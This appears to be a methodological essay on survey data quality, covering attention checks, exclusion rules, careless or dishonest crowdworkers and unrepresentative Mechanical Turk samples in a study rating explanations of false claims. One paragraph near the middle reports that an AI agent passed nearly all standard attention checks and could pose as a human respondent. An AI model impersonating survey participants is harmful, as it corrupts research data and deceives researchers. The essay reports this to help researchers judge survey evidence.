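A comprehension question tests whether people understood the material. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, discuss an experiment in which people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82 per cent got each question right on the first attempt, and 66 per cent got all three right. Passing this kind of check is more informative because it shows understanding as well as reading, but failing is harder to interpret,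 since a careful reader can fail if the text is confusing. In a study of explanations, that confusion is one of the things researchers want to measure, so they would do better to ask about the claim than about the explanations.

A consistency check compares two answers from the same person. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) repeated some items and excluded people whose two answers differed by two or more points on more than two occasions. Together with a second set of trick items, this reduced the sample from 339 respondents to 307. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) compared people's multiple-choice answers with their typed reasons, and discarded 30 of 285 people whose reasons were missing, very short or at odds with their choices. Passing shows that the answers depend on something stable, usually the content, but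 a person who clicks the same place every time also passes a repeated item.

Completion time can help identify careless answers without adding a question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, excluded anyone who finished in less than a third of the median time. For a survey with a median of 20 minutes, the cutoff would be about seven minutes. Passing shows only that a person had time to read, and someone who leaves the page open while doing something else will also pass. If most people rush, the median falls and the rule catches fewer of them.

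Some researchers ask workers directly whether they are paying attention. *Learning to Pay Attention* also describes a survey that asked 2,277 Mechanical Turk workers to agree or disagree with the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey." This catches people who admit they aren't reading and people who click blindly. In the first study by Oppenheimer and colleagues, students who failed an attention check reported about the same motivation as those who passed (5.5 against 5.6 out of 9), although they finished faster, averaging 153 seconds against 191.

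### A check that raters knew about

Dai and colleagues told their raters about the attention check and then asked a question with a predefined answer. They don't give its wording. Clifford and Jerit (2015) cite evidence that warnings can be effective, although warnings may also push people towards answers that make them look good. But a rater who expects a check can skim for the question that looks out of place and read only that one, so the 92 per cent who passed could have done so without reading any of the explanations.

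A check in the same format as the task would be harder to spot. The researchers could include a triad in which one explanation belongs to a different claim. A careful rater should pick that explanation as the worst, while someone clicking at random would pick it a third of the time, and would pick it in both of two such triads one time in nine. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they made two of each participant's twelve claims attention checks.

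Even a well-hidden check measures attention with error. Nakamura and Imai examine four checks that Berinsky and colleagues used in an experiment. Pass rates ranged from 69 to 81 per cent, and the correlations between pairs of checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many people who failed one passed another. The three questions about false news follow the same pattern. About 82 per cent of people would have passed all three if each question measured the same attention perfectly, and 56 per cent (the product of the pass rates) if the results were unrelated. The actual figure was 66 per cent, which is closer to what unrelated questions would give.

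Nakamura and Imai show that three checks are enough to correct for this error. In a simplified count, there are seven unknowns: the share of people who were paying attention and, for each check, the pass rate among attentive people and among inattentive people. Three pass-or-fail checks produce eight patterns of results. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100 per cent, so they give seven independent numbers, which can determine the seven unknowns. Two checks give three numbers for five unknowns, and a single check, such as the one Dai and colleagues used, gives one number for three.

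The method assumes that errors on different checks are independent. Three near-copies of the same trick question would violate this, because an experienced worker who recognises one recognises them all. When the assumption holds, the correction can change the estimated effect. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally in an article that emphasised either free speech or public safety. The estimated effect of this difference in emphasis was larger for attentive people than for all participants or for those who had passed the observed checks.

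### The check hidden in the best and worst picks

Raters in the counterfactual study who read both questions and compared the texts should have picked different explanations as best and worst. They picked the same explanation for both in 217 answers in Survey 1 and 594 in Survey 2. Dai and colleagues deliberately allowed this because they thought the task was intuitive for anyone who read the instructions. They only dropped these answers, but the count is also evidence about the answers they kept.

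If a careless rater clicks at random on both screens, the two clicks land on the same explanation one time in three. The total number of careless answers should therefore be three times the number in which the clicks coincide. The other two thirds of careless answers, in which the clicks differ, look exactly like real preferences.

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters recruited | 425 | 625 |
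| Raters who failed the attention check | 33 | 54 |
| Answers from the others, at five claims each | 1,960 | 2,855 |
| Answers with the same pick for best and worst | 217 (11%) | 594 (21%) |
| Careless answers, if careless raters click at random | 33% | 62% |
| Random answers among those left after dropping coinciding picks | 25% | 53% |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts and depend on the assumption about random clicks. The paper does not report them. If the figures of 217 and 594 already exclude the practice claim, the careless shares rise to about 42 and 78 per cent.

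Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, apply the same reasoning to a large American election survey. It asked about two opposite proposals, always to allow abortion and to make it illegal in all circumstances. About 5 per cent of people in 2020 and 6 per cent in 2022 supported both, although the polling firm had already removed people who rushed, skipped too many questions or typed nonsense. The contradiction would catch only a quarter of people who answer at random and half of those who give the same answer to every question. Blatte and Schaffner therefore treat their count of careless respondents as too low, by an amount that depends on the way those respondents choose their answers.

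The same uncertainty applies to the counterfactual study. Careless raters who click the same place on both screens always pick the same text as best and worst. If all careless raters did that, the careless shares would be only 11 and 21 per cent, and dropping the coinciding answers would remove all the careless ones. Raters with a weaker habit fall in between. For example, someone who clicks the top text half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time gives coinciding answers 37.5 per cent of the time. The careless share can also be underestimated, since a careless rater who always clicks the top text as best and the bottom one as worst never gives coinciding answers.

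Some raters may also have read the explanations carefully but missed the switch from "best" to "worst", and so picked the same favourite again. The second screen showed the same texts in the same places, and only one word of the question had to change. If the matching answers came from this mistake, the remaining answers are sound, and Dai and colleagues were right to drop only the matching ones.

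It is hard to see why slips would be nearly twice as common in Survey 2, which had the same screens and procedure. A different batch of workers could explain the rise, but that fits carelessness at least as well as misreading. Three further checks on the data could help to settle it:

- Misreaders should mostly repeat the explanation that other raters preferred, while random clickers should repeat all three types equally often.
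- Misreaders who wrote a reason after each pick should have praised the same text twice.
- Careless raters should coincide again and again, while slips should be spread thinly over many people.

Dai and colleagues report none of these. The most likely answer is a mixture, with a careless share of between a fifth and three fifths in Survey 2.

### What the remaining random answers do to the result

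Dropping only the coinciding answers keeps two thirds of the random ones. Because the explanations were shown in random order, these remaining random answers should pick each type as best about a third of the time, which pulls every share towards a third. In Survey 2, the affirmative counterfactual received 44 per cent of the best picks. If 53 per cent of the answers were random, about 17.5 of those 44 points came from random answers and 26.5 from the other 47 per cent of answers. Careful raters would then have picked the counterfactual about 56 per cent of the time. The same calculation for Survey 1 raises the affirmative form's share from 40 to 42 per cent.

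Carelessness of this kind therefore makes the counterfactual's lead look smaller than it was. It may also help explain why the counterfactual did equally well with or without faulty text, since any drop among careful raters would appear at about half its size. But a careless rater who always picks the longest sentence as best would choose the counterfactual every time, wherever it appeared on the screen.

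A different exclusion rule would have removed many more random answers. Each rater had five chances to pick the same explanation as both best and worst, so researchers can judge raters as well as answers. The table assumes that random raters click at random throughout and that careful raters make this mistake on 2 per cent of claims, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | Random raters' answers removed | Careful raters' answers removed |
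|---|---|---|
| Drop only the coinciding answers | 33% | 2% |
| Drop raters with two or more coinciding answers in five | 54% | 0.4% |
| Drop raters with at least one coinciding answer in five | 87% | 10% |

Rules that exclude whole raters work less well if attention comes and goes. Blatte and Schaffner found that only about 2 per cent of people contradicted themselves on both pairs tested, while more did so on just one. A rater who reads the first two claims and then stops reading would still give some good answers, which the third rule would discard.

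### Familiar inventions and missing answers

In 59 per cent of answers in Survey 1 and 50 per cent in Survey 2, raters said they already knew a claim that FEVER's annotators had made up. These shares also look oddly high. Random clicks on "yes" and "no" would produce 50 per cent.

Random clicking cannot be the whole explanation, however. In Survey 1, raters who said they knew the claim judged it to be real 88 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who didn't, and random answers would show no such link. People may have recognised the subject and believed the claim because it sounded familiar, or some raters may have chosen the agreeable answers, "yes" and "accurate", each time. Blatte and Schaffner describe a 2020 study by Kennedy and colleagues of respondents who approved of everything they were asked about. In that study, 84 per cent of all the "bogus" respondents passed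 traditional attention checks.

Careless raters would probably also distort the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar claims. In the election survey, people who identified themselves as members of a small minority by answering "yes" to a single question were more likely to contradict themselves, so careless answers were concentrated in the smaller group. A single "yes" also defines the familiar group in the counterfactual study. If careless raters were concentrated there, that group's picks should be closer to an even split than the unfamiliar group's. They are in Survey 2 but not in Survey 1, and the difference in Survey 2 could be due to chance.

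The results tables also contain fewer answers than expected, with 988 for Survey 1 and 965 for Survey 2. In Survey 1, 392 raters passed the check and judged four usable claims each, giving 1,568 answers. Subtracting the 217 coinciding answers leaves 1,351, or more if some of those came from the practice claim. The same steps leave at least 1,690 for Survey 2.

Survey 1 probably has fewer answers than expected because Dai and colleagues used only explanations without system errors in that analysis. If they removed the faulty ones after collecting the answers, about 1,060 answers would remain, or about 950 if they also removed the claims with faults in the FEVER data. The actual number, 988, is between the two. They kept the faulty explanations in Survey 2, so this reason does not apply there, and at least 725 answers, 43 per cent of those that should remain, are missing for no stated reason.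 Some workers may have left the survey early.

If the stated exclusions were the only ones, the 594 coinciding answers would make up 38 per cent of the total (594 out of 1,559). That is more than would be expected if every rater had made both choices independently at random. Either many raters clicked the same place twice or misread the question, or the total of 1,559 leaves out answers that the researchers removed for other reasons.

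Including the missing answers would probably not overturn the main result. If they had split evenly among the three explanations, the counterfactual's share of best picks would have fallen from 44 to 39 per cent. For it to fall to a third, raters would have had to choose the counterfactual in only 19 per cent of the missing answers. The paper does not give the rule used to remove these answers, so readers can't tell whether they resembled the others.

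### The case against throwing people out

The first experiments by Oppenheimer and colleagues support removing careless answers. The researchers asked 213 students how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. Half read that it came from a fancy resort and half that it came from a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people pay more at the resort, but the full sample showed no difference. The 46 per cent of students who failed the attention check gave widely varying prices, while the rest would pay $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. However, the evidence that students who passed and students who failed reacted differently to the seller is weak, because the test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.125).

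One objection to excluding people who fail attention checks is that it changes who is in the sample. Berinsky and colleagues found that women and older people were more likely to pass their checks, and black respondents were less likely to. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (2019) also concludes that inattention does not occur completely at random and that ignoring this can distort estimates. Blatte and Schaffner cite a replication of a climate survey in which nearly 58 per cent failed the check, and those who failed differed from those who passed in education and on five attitudes.

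How much this skew matters depends on whether the groups also prefer different explanations. Suppose half of 1,000 raters have a degree. Among graduates, 90 per cent pass the check and 50 per cent prefer the counterfactual. Among non-graduates, 60 per cent pass and 40 per cent prefer it. Excluding those who fail raises the share of graduates from 50 to 60 per cent, but the counterfactual's share rises only from 45 to 46 per cent. Skew is a bigger problem for results about a particular group, such as readers without a degree, because the exclusions keep only the most diligent of them. Gallup advises researchers to check the sample's demographic make-up whenever they remove cases.

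The other objection is that excluding people who fail a check can bias a comparison if the check comes after the groups have seen different things. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show this in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, and they identified 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had excluded people this way. One of their proofs applies easily to a study of explanations.

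Suppose 300 people read explanation A and 300 others read explanation B. Both groups then answer a comprehension question about the text they read and judge the claim. In each group, 100 people would understand only A, 100 would understand only B, and 100 would understand either. Whichever explanation they read, the people who would understand only B judge the claim correctly and everyone else judges it incorrectly, so neither explanation has any effect on the judgments.

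In group A, 200 people pass the attention check: those who understand only explanation A and those who understand either explanation. All of them judge the claim wrongly. In group B, 200 people also pass, but they include the 100 who always judge correctly. After the exclusions, explanation B therefore seems to raise accuracy from zero to 50 per cent. Comparing pass rates would not reveal the problem, because the rate is two thirds in both groups.

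Aronow and colleagues found a milder version in real data when they repeated an experiment on public support for nuclear strikes with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers. Two groups failed the check at similar rates, 6.4 and 7.5 per cent, but women made up 25 per cent of those who failed in one group and 64 per cent in the other. Dropping everyone who failed changed the results. The original researchers had reported that support rose steadily as nuclear weapons' advantage in effectiveness over conventional ones grew. With everyone included, a moderate advantage raised support almost as much as a large one.

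This bias does not affect the main comparison in the counterfactual study, because every rater saw all three explanations, so excluding a rater removes their answers about all three. It could affect a comparison between the half of raters who picked the best first and the half who picked the worst first, since question order may influence who repeats a pick. It would matter most in an experiment like the later one by Hsu and colleagues, in which one group read explanations and another saw only a warning label.

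### Checks first, rules in advance

The simplest way to address the timing objection is to put the attention check before anything that differs between groups. What the groups see later then cannot affect who passes, and Aronow and colleagues agree that excluding people who fail it does not bias the comparison. The result applies only to people attentive enough to pass. Nakamura and Imai point out that an early check may also make people wary and change how they answer afterwards.

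Putting the check early also lets researchers keep the people who fail it. In their second study, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check first and made 144 students repeat it until they passed. Fifty failed the first time; 35 of them passed on the second attempt, nine on the third, five on the fourth and one on the fifth. These 50 students then said they would pay $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, close to the $2.96 and $2.02 given by those who passed the first time. This suggests that people failed the check in the first study because they weren't reading, not because they were a different kind of person.

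Results outside a university may be less encouraging. Blatte and Schaffner told people in an online survey when their answers contradicted each other, but this did not make them more attentive for the rest of the survey. However, the polling firm had already removed the most careless people, and a notice about a mistake is weaker than a page that will not let anyone continue. A rater who has to pass a check to get paid will learn to pass it, but may go back to skimming on the next page.

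Registering the exclusion rules before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing, even unintentionally, the rule that gives the result they hoped for. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) registered a rule that participants must pass at least two of three checks. Of the 2,171 people who finished, 2,121 passed all three and 38 passed two, so the final sample was 2,159. Requiring all three would have removed 50 people instead of 12. The difference hardly matters here, but in a survey where a third of people fail a check, the choice of rule could decide the result. A pass rate above 99 per cent may mean that the checks were easy.

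Reporting results with and without exclusions takes little extra work. Berinsky and colleagues recommend showing results for attentive and inattentive people and considering how differences between the groups may affect those results. For a best-and-worst study, that means one table with every answer and one after the exclusions, along with the number of answers each rule removed. If the counterfactual's share rises as the rules get stricter, the excluded answers were probably mostly noise. If it falls, the careless raters were favouring it, perhaps for its length or distinctive wording.

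None of these rules can establish whether a person is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an AI agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, conclude that language models can answer ordinary attention and comprehension questions, arguably better than people can. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is a much narrower feat than staying undetected on a platform that tracks accounts and devices over time. One of these co-authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. A passed check is now weak evidence that a person was reading, so researchers depend more on how the platform verifies its workers.

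## Who the raters are

Careful raters can want different things from an explanation, so a survey's results depend on who took it as well as how attentively they read. Dai and colleagues published a table of their raters' age, gender, politics, ethnicity and education. These raters look very little like the American public, and some may not have described themselves truthfully.

### Populations, frames and samples

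The population is the whole group a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For a study of explanations, it could be all American adults, the readers of a fact-checking site, or only people who believe a false claim. Dai and colleagues do not name their population, but they caution that Mechanical Turk workers are not nationally representative, which suggests they had the whole country in mind.

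A sampling frame is a list of everyone in the population, or as close to it as researchers can get. Gallup gives the example of all household addresses. Researchers who draw from the frame at random know each person's chance of selection, so they can calculate how far the sample's answers are likely to be from the population's. This is a probability sample, and it can support a statement such as "44 per cent of American adults would pick this explanation, give or take three points". That margin is too narrow because many people refuse to take part, but Gallup says research has consistently found these samples more accurate than the alternatives.

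A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to recruit. Jerit and Barabas (2023) describe the usual online version, in which people respond to advertisements or pop-up invitations. Pollsters call such samples "opt-in" because the respondents select themselves. Mechanical Turk had no sampling frame, so nobody can calculate a given American's chance of being included, except that it was zero for people without an account.

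A convenience sample can show what its own members preferred. To generalize further, researchers need an argument that other people would choose the same way, and recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't show this. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out that only a small and very unusual fraction of people try to get into surveys for the money, but that this is still a lot of people.

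A quota sample is a convenience sample with a set number of places for each kind of person. For example, the recruiter might accept 490 men and 510 women, and turn away more men once their places are full. For *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, the survey company Qualtrics supplied 9,030 Americans chosen to match the Census on gender, age, region, race, income and education, and the sample came very close on all six. The paper accurately describes the sample as representative with respect to those targets. It may still be unusual in other ways, such as how much its members like reading.

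Dai and colleagues suggest that future work recruit representative samples or use other platforms such as Prolific. When a recruitment platform sells a "representative sample", it usually means a quota sample, though buyers can easily assume it means more. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels (quoted in Langer, 2026). It also considers a margin of sampling error misleading for these panels.

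Pew Research Center compared ten survey samples and found that how closely a sample matched the public on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education was a poor predictor of the accuracy of its answers.

Weighting adjusts the answers after the survey instead of controlling who takes it. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the sample and 20 per cent of the population, each of its members counts double. A weighted convenience sample can match the population on the traits used in the weights, but how well it represents the population in other ways depends on whether the respondents in each group resemble the rest of that group.

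### Young, male and very highly educated

The national age and gender figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). The national education figures, which cover people aged 25 and over, come from Census data in CC Daily's *DataPoints* (2025).

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 62% | 70% | 49% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 84% | 84% | 34% of adults |
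| Aged 45 or over | 13% | 12% | 54% of adults |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 91.5% | 81.5% | 39% |
| Master's degree or higher | 25% | 31% | 15% |
| High school diploma or less | 3% | 8.5% | 36% |

The national figures are a few years newer than the surveys, but this hardly matters because people aged 25 to 44 made up 34 per cent of adults in both 2020 and 2025.

Age explains only a small part of the gap in education. According to the Census Bureau (2025), 42.8 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 39 have at least a bachelor's degree. That is the highest share of any age group it lists, but less than half the share in Survey 1. The surplus of men should have lowered the survey's share slightly, since 37.1 per cent of men and 40.1 per cent of women have a degree.

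Other samples also skew towards educated people, but much less. In Pew's ten samples, an average of 21 per cent of people had no more than a high school education, about half the national share. Of about 600 American Mechanical Turk workers who judged claims for Soprano, 61 per cent were graduates.

The share of raters with a degree fell by ten percentage points between two surveys that used the same filters, and the share of men rose by eight. Dai and colleagues call the two groups demographically similar, but chance would rarely produce differences that large in samples of this size. Even two groups recruited in the same way from the same platform were therefore not interchangeable.

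### A skewed pool or invented identities?

Part of the skew is probably real. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites an early study by Berinsky and colleagues that found very few older adults on Mechanical Turk and a workforce more liberal than the country. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite evidence that an influx of new workers in March 2020 made samples less attentive but more like the American public. Dai and colleagues probably ran their surveys after that, which makes their 91.5 per cent share of graduates more surprising.

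The other possibility is that some workers gave false details about themselves. Paid surveys often accept only certain kinds of respondents, and an American graduate in their thirties probably qualifies for more of them than a retired person without a degree. A worker who had learned this might give the same profile in every survey. In these surveys the questions about age and education came last, when the answers could no longer affect who was accepted, but some workers might still have given a false profile out of habit.

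Random clicking does not explain the raters' demographic answers well. The best and worst picks suggest that a third of raters in Survey 1 and 62 per cent in Survey 2 clicked at random. If they had done the same on the education question, which had nine options including "prefer not to answer", each option would have received at least about 4 per cent of the answers in Survey 1 and 7 per cent in Survey 2. But nobody in Survey 1 and only 0.4 per cent in Survey 2 reported having less than a high school education. Even raters who were careless about the explanations must have chosen their demographic answers on purpose. They may have told the truth, since giving one's age takes no effort, or they may have entered the profile they usually give in surveys.

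To help tell a skewed pool from a dishonest one, researchers could ask for a year of birth at the start and an age at the end. In *Comparison of US Panel Vendors for Online Surveys*, which recruited from seven companies, mismatched birth dates were a bigger problem than mismatched postcodes or other details. Asking twice catches people who make up answers as they go, but not those who keep to one invented profile. A record that the platform has checked against an identity document would be better evidence.

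Relationships between traits are harder to fake. In the real population, older people are less likely to have a degree than younger people, and men are slightly less likely than women. Raters who each invent a plausible person have no reason to reproduce those patterns as a group. Dai and colleagues published only totals, so readers can't check whether the older raters were less educated than the younger ones.

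Approval filters probably didn't screen out such workers, because Kay (2025) found contradictory answers on Mechanical Turk even among "high-reputation" participants. The education gap is large enough to make some misreporting likely, but the published table doesn't prove it.

### When a skewed sample gives the wrong answer

As with exclusions for failed attention checks, a skewed sample misleads about an average preference only if the over-represented trait also changes the preference. Suppose graduates make up 40 per cent of the population but 80 per cent of the raters, which is close to the situation in Survey 2. Raters choose between a counterfactual and a summary, and 60 per cent of graduates prefer the counterfactual. The result then depends on what everyone else prefers:

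| Non-graduates who prefer the counterfactual | Result among the raters | Result in the population |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 45% | 57% | 51% |
| 35% | 55% | 45% |

If non-graduates have the same preferences as graduates, the skew does not affect the result. If only 45 per cent of non-graduates prefer the leading explanation, the survey shows the right winner but exaggerates its lead. If only 35 per cent do, it shows the wrong winner. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the overall result alone, because 60, 57 and 55 per cent all look like modest wins.

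Weighting can correct for having too many graduates. With 1,000 raters, each of the 800 graduates counts as half a person and each of the 200 non-graduates counts as three. In the last row, 480 graduates and 70 non-graduates chose the counterfactual, which gives 240 + 210 = 450 weighted votes out of 1,000, or 45 per cent, the correct figure. But because the weighted result depends so heavily on 200 people, it is only about as precise as one from 500 raters who needed no weighting. In Survey 1, about 35 people without a degree would have had to stand for 61 per cent of adults, and the result from the 425 raters would have been only about as precise as one from 90.

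Weighting by education works only if the non-graduates in the survey resemble those outside it. The survey company Verasight describes how it can make results worse. If less educated people rarely take a political survey, and the few who do are unusually interested in politics, weighting gives those unusual people more influence on the result. The same could happen in a survey about explanations. Suppose that 35 per cent of all non-graduates prefer the counterfactual, but 70 per cent of those who take paid surveys do, perhaps because they are used to reading odd instructions. The unweighted result is 62 per cent and the weighted one is 66 per cent, while the true figure is 45 per cent.

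Weighting also fails when raters invent identities. Suppose the 1,000 raters include 400 graduates and 600 non-graduates, the same proportions as the population, but 400 of the non-graduates claim to have a degree. With the preferences in the last row, the plain average is 45 per cent, which is correct. Weighting down the 800 claimed graduates to match the population changes the result to 40 per cent. Researchers therefore need some reason to trust what raters said about their education before weighting by it.

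Dai and colleagues do not break down the choices in Survey 2 by education, age, gender or politics, so we can't tell whether education mattered. The counterfactual won about 57 per cent of its pairings with the summaries, in a group where 81.5 per cent had a degree. For that lead to disappear among American adults, graduates would have had to prefer the counterfactual 60 per cent of the time and everyone else about 44 per cent. A gap of 16 points is large but conceivable, because the counterfactual sentence puts one statement inside another, which people who read less may find harder to follow.

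### Traits that change judgments of false claims

Prior belief is the only rater trait that can be checked, because raters scored each claim before learning that it was false. In Survey 2, 552 responses came from people who had judged the claim real and 413 from people who had judged it fake. Across the combined published subgroups, the counterfactual explanation received 42 per cent of best picks among believers and 47 per cent among doubters, with best-minus-worst scores of 0.10 and 0.19.

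The difference in best picks could easily be chance. If it is real, the counterfactual appeals most to people who already doubt the claim and so need it least. It still led in both groups, so a different mix of believers and doubters would not have changed the winner. The share of pairings it won differs by about four points between the groups (55 per cent against 59), a quarter of the gap by education that would be needed to erase its lead.

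Many crowdworkers in these samples believe false claims. In 2022, Draws, Soprano and colleagues found that workers doing fact-checking tasks generally overestimated how true statements were, and that their belief in science, overconfidence and feelings about a statement could affect their judgments. Soprano also found, in a thesis, that timing and experience influence the quality of judgments, which improved over time in longer-running studies.

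Raters' politics matter most when the claims are political. In a 2020 study, La Barbera and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to trust statements that matched their political views, even if experts had marked those statements false. Among the 600 workers in Soprano's thesis, 47 per cent were Democrats and 22.5 per cent were Republicans, so an average of their judgments would reflect Democrats' doubts much more than Republicans'. The raters of the counterfactuals were more evenly divided. In Survey 2, 43 per cent called themselves liberal or very liberal and 37 per cent conservative or very conservative. Their politics probably made little difference to which explanation they liked, because few people have a political stake in whether Black Panther is only a comic book.

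A sample with too many liberals could matter more when the claims come from a site such as PolitiFact. Many earlier researchers in psychology and political science doubted that facts could change political views, because they thought people reason in defence of what they already believe. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) contrasts this with more recent evidence that people usually move towards the facts they are given. If people on both sides respond to a correction in the same direction, a sample with too many liberals would give a wrong estimate of how many Americans believe a political claim, but could still rank the corrections in the right order.

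However, people may like or dislike a correction's wording whether or not they accept the correction.

Raters' trust in fact-checkers could have affected their picks, and the survey could not detect this. A rater who didn't accept the verdict still had to choose the best explanation of it, perhaps by picking whichever seemed least annoying. Dai and colleagues did not ask whether raters agreed with the verdict. Asking would have let them compare raters who accepted it with those who didn't, and would probably be more useful in a study of political claims than another question about age.

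Position effects are stronger among people with less schooling, so a sample in which nearly everyone has a degree may also show smaller effects than a fact-checking site's readers would.

### Nine samples compared

In *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026), Stagnaro and colleagues compared nine online sources of participants by giving the same survey to 13,053 people. They measured response validity, meaning whether people answered attentively and honestly, and how closely each sample resembled the population in demographics, attitudes and reactions to experiments. Samples with demographic quotas tended to be more representative, even on traits the quotas did not cover, but their answers were often less valid.

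According to an online summary of the paper, the benchmark was the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, and the samples fell into three groups for validity. Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect were in the top group, while Lucid and Mechanical Turk without extra screening were in the bottom group. However, Lucid and Forthright came closest to the benchmark. Mechanical Turk did worse than the others on nearly every measure.

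The quotas probably did not make people careless. Stagnaro and colleagues sampled Prolific and Connect both with and without quotas, and all four samples were in the top group. Phone use is a likelier cause. About 70 per cent of respondents on Lucid and Forthright used a phone, compared with fewer than 10 per cent elsewhere. Three explanations that fit side by side on a laptop may fill several screens on a phone, and a reader may not bother to scroll up to compare them. But many people also read news on their phones, so excluding phone users would remove a real difficulty that the explanations have to overcome.

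Two attention checks at the start of the survey raised the average validity score from 0.771 to 0.822, and the weakest samples gained most. Dropping the people who failed did not make the samples noticeably less representative, though stricter filtering did start to distort the Lucid sample.

In the US population, black Americans lean towards the Democrats and men are more likely than women to support Donald Trump, but these patterns appeared only in the more representative samples. Some respondents in the other samples may have misreported their identity, although careless answers would also weaken the patterns.

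### Can a convenience sample stand in for the public?

Many researchers use convenience samples because experiments on them often give the same results as experiments on the public. Coppock and McClellan (2019) repeated experiments on Lucid and got estimates very similar to the originals, as Berinsky and colleagues had done earlier on Mechanical Turk. Coppock and McClellan add that a sample that worked for one experiment may fail for the next.

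Critics accept that some of these samples give accurate results, but doubt that anyone can know in advance which ones will. *Who are the online panelists* (2025) concedes that a panel survey could in theory come close to a high-quality probability survey, but argues that panel members as a group cannot represent the general population. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) ran the same behavioural experiments on one in-person and ten online panels, with more than 11,000 people in all. The effects differed between panels, which the researchers attribute to traits that studies usually leave out.

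The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an average effect depends on the sample in the same way as the average preference in the example about graduates. If an experiment has the same effect on everyone, any group will reproduce it. Stagnaro and colleagues included two well-known experiments. In one, people respond differently to the same risky choice depending on whether it is worded in terms of gains or losses. This effect appeared in every sample and did not vary with demographics. In the other, people judge spending on "welfare" differently from spending on "the poor". That effect also appeared in every sample, but only the more representative samples showed that its size varied with party, race and age. Weighting recovered the average effect, even on Mechanical Turk, but not the differences between groups.

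The second finding means that if a survey on a convenience platform finds that graduates and non-graduates, or liberals and conservatives, like the same explanation, the sample may have been unable to show a difference. Tastes in explanations may also vary more than reactions to a change in wording, in which case successful replications of experiments only partly support polls of preferences. The ranking of the explanations is more reliable than the exact shares. In the example about graduates, the raters' percentage was wrong in two of the three rows, but the winner was wrong in only one.

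Selection can also create a link between two traits within a sample if both affect who takes part (Thompson and Pickett, 2019). Suppose knowledge and patience are unrelated in a town of 100 people, where 25 have both, 25 have only knowledge, 25 have only patience and 25 have neither. Everyone except those with neither joins a survey platform. Among the members, all of the less knowledgeable people are patient but only half of the knowledgeable ones are. A researcher would wrongly conclude that knowledge makes people impatient, when the link exists only because people with neither trait didn't join. An apparent difference between well-informed and poorly informed raters could arise in the same way, and neither a larger sample nor an attention check would remove it.

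A researcher interested in a particular group therefore does better to recruit enough of its members than to rely on weights afterwards. In Survey 2, about 115 raters reported having no degree. Reserving half the places for people without degrees would have raised that to about 310 without increasing the total, enough to see whether they chose differently from graduates. This would help only if those raters really had no degree.

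## Mechanical Turk's record and what replaces it

Whether raters are who they say they are depends largely on the platform that supplies them. Dai and colleagues used Mechanical Turk in its last years, after other researchers had found that the quality of its data was falling. A reader learns little from the platform's name and the approval filter alone, because studies from 2011 and 2024 can share both and still recruit very different people.

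### Early tests and their blind spot

Psychologists first checked Mechanical Turk with personality questionnaires. They used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same trait and has a maximum of 1. Buhrmester and colleagues (2011) got alphas within 0.01 of those from people tested in person, even when they paid workers as little as one cent, according to the review in Douglas, Ewell and Brauer's *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023). Berinsky and colleagues (2012) then reproduced well-known biases in judgment and decision-making. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reports that Crump and colleagues found reaction-time tasks also worked, with limited exceptions. Kay (2025) reports in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* that by the first half of 2015, more than 40 per cent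 of the articles in two leading social psychology journals included at least one Mechanical Turk study.

Alpha can be high even when people don't read the questions. If every question about a trait points the same way, someone who clicks "agree" all the way down the page looks consistent. Douglas and colleagues warn that this may have made some early results, including those from 2011, less accurate. Their own questionnaire had equal numbers of statements for and against each trait, so the same habit lowers alpha. Alphas on it ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 for Mechanical Turk workers and from 0.79 to 0.92 for people from Prolific and CloudResearch. The stricter test may account for part of the drop since 2011, but Douglas and colleagues also cite a study that found more incoherent, contradictory and impossible answers on Mechanical Turk after 2015.

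### Workers who were not in the United States

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a sudden rise in bad answers, many from a small set of map locations. They suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically. TurkPrime, a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk and is now called CloudResearch, traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, buildings full of rentable computers that can make someone connecting from abroad appear to be in the United States. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*, TurkPrime then surveyed 140 people from those locations and 100 from elsewhere. Both groups passed the tasks meant to catch bots. The server-farm group did worse on an English test and on questions about American culture, and almost all their written answers were ungrammatical. TurkPrime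 concluded that they were people with limited English.

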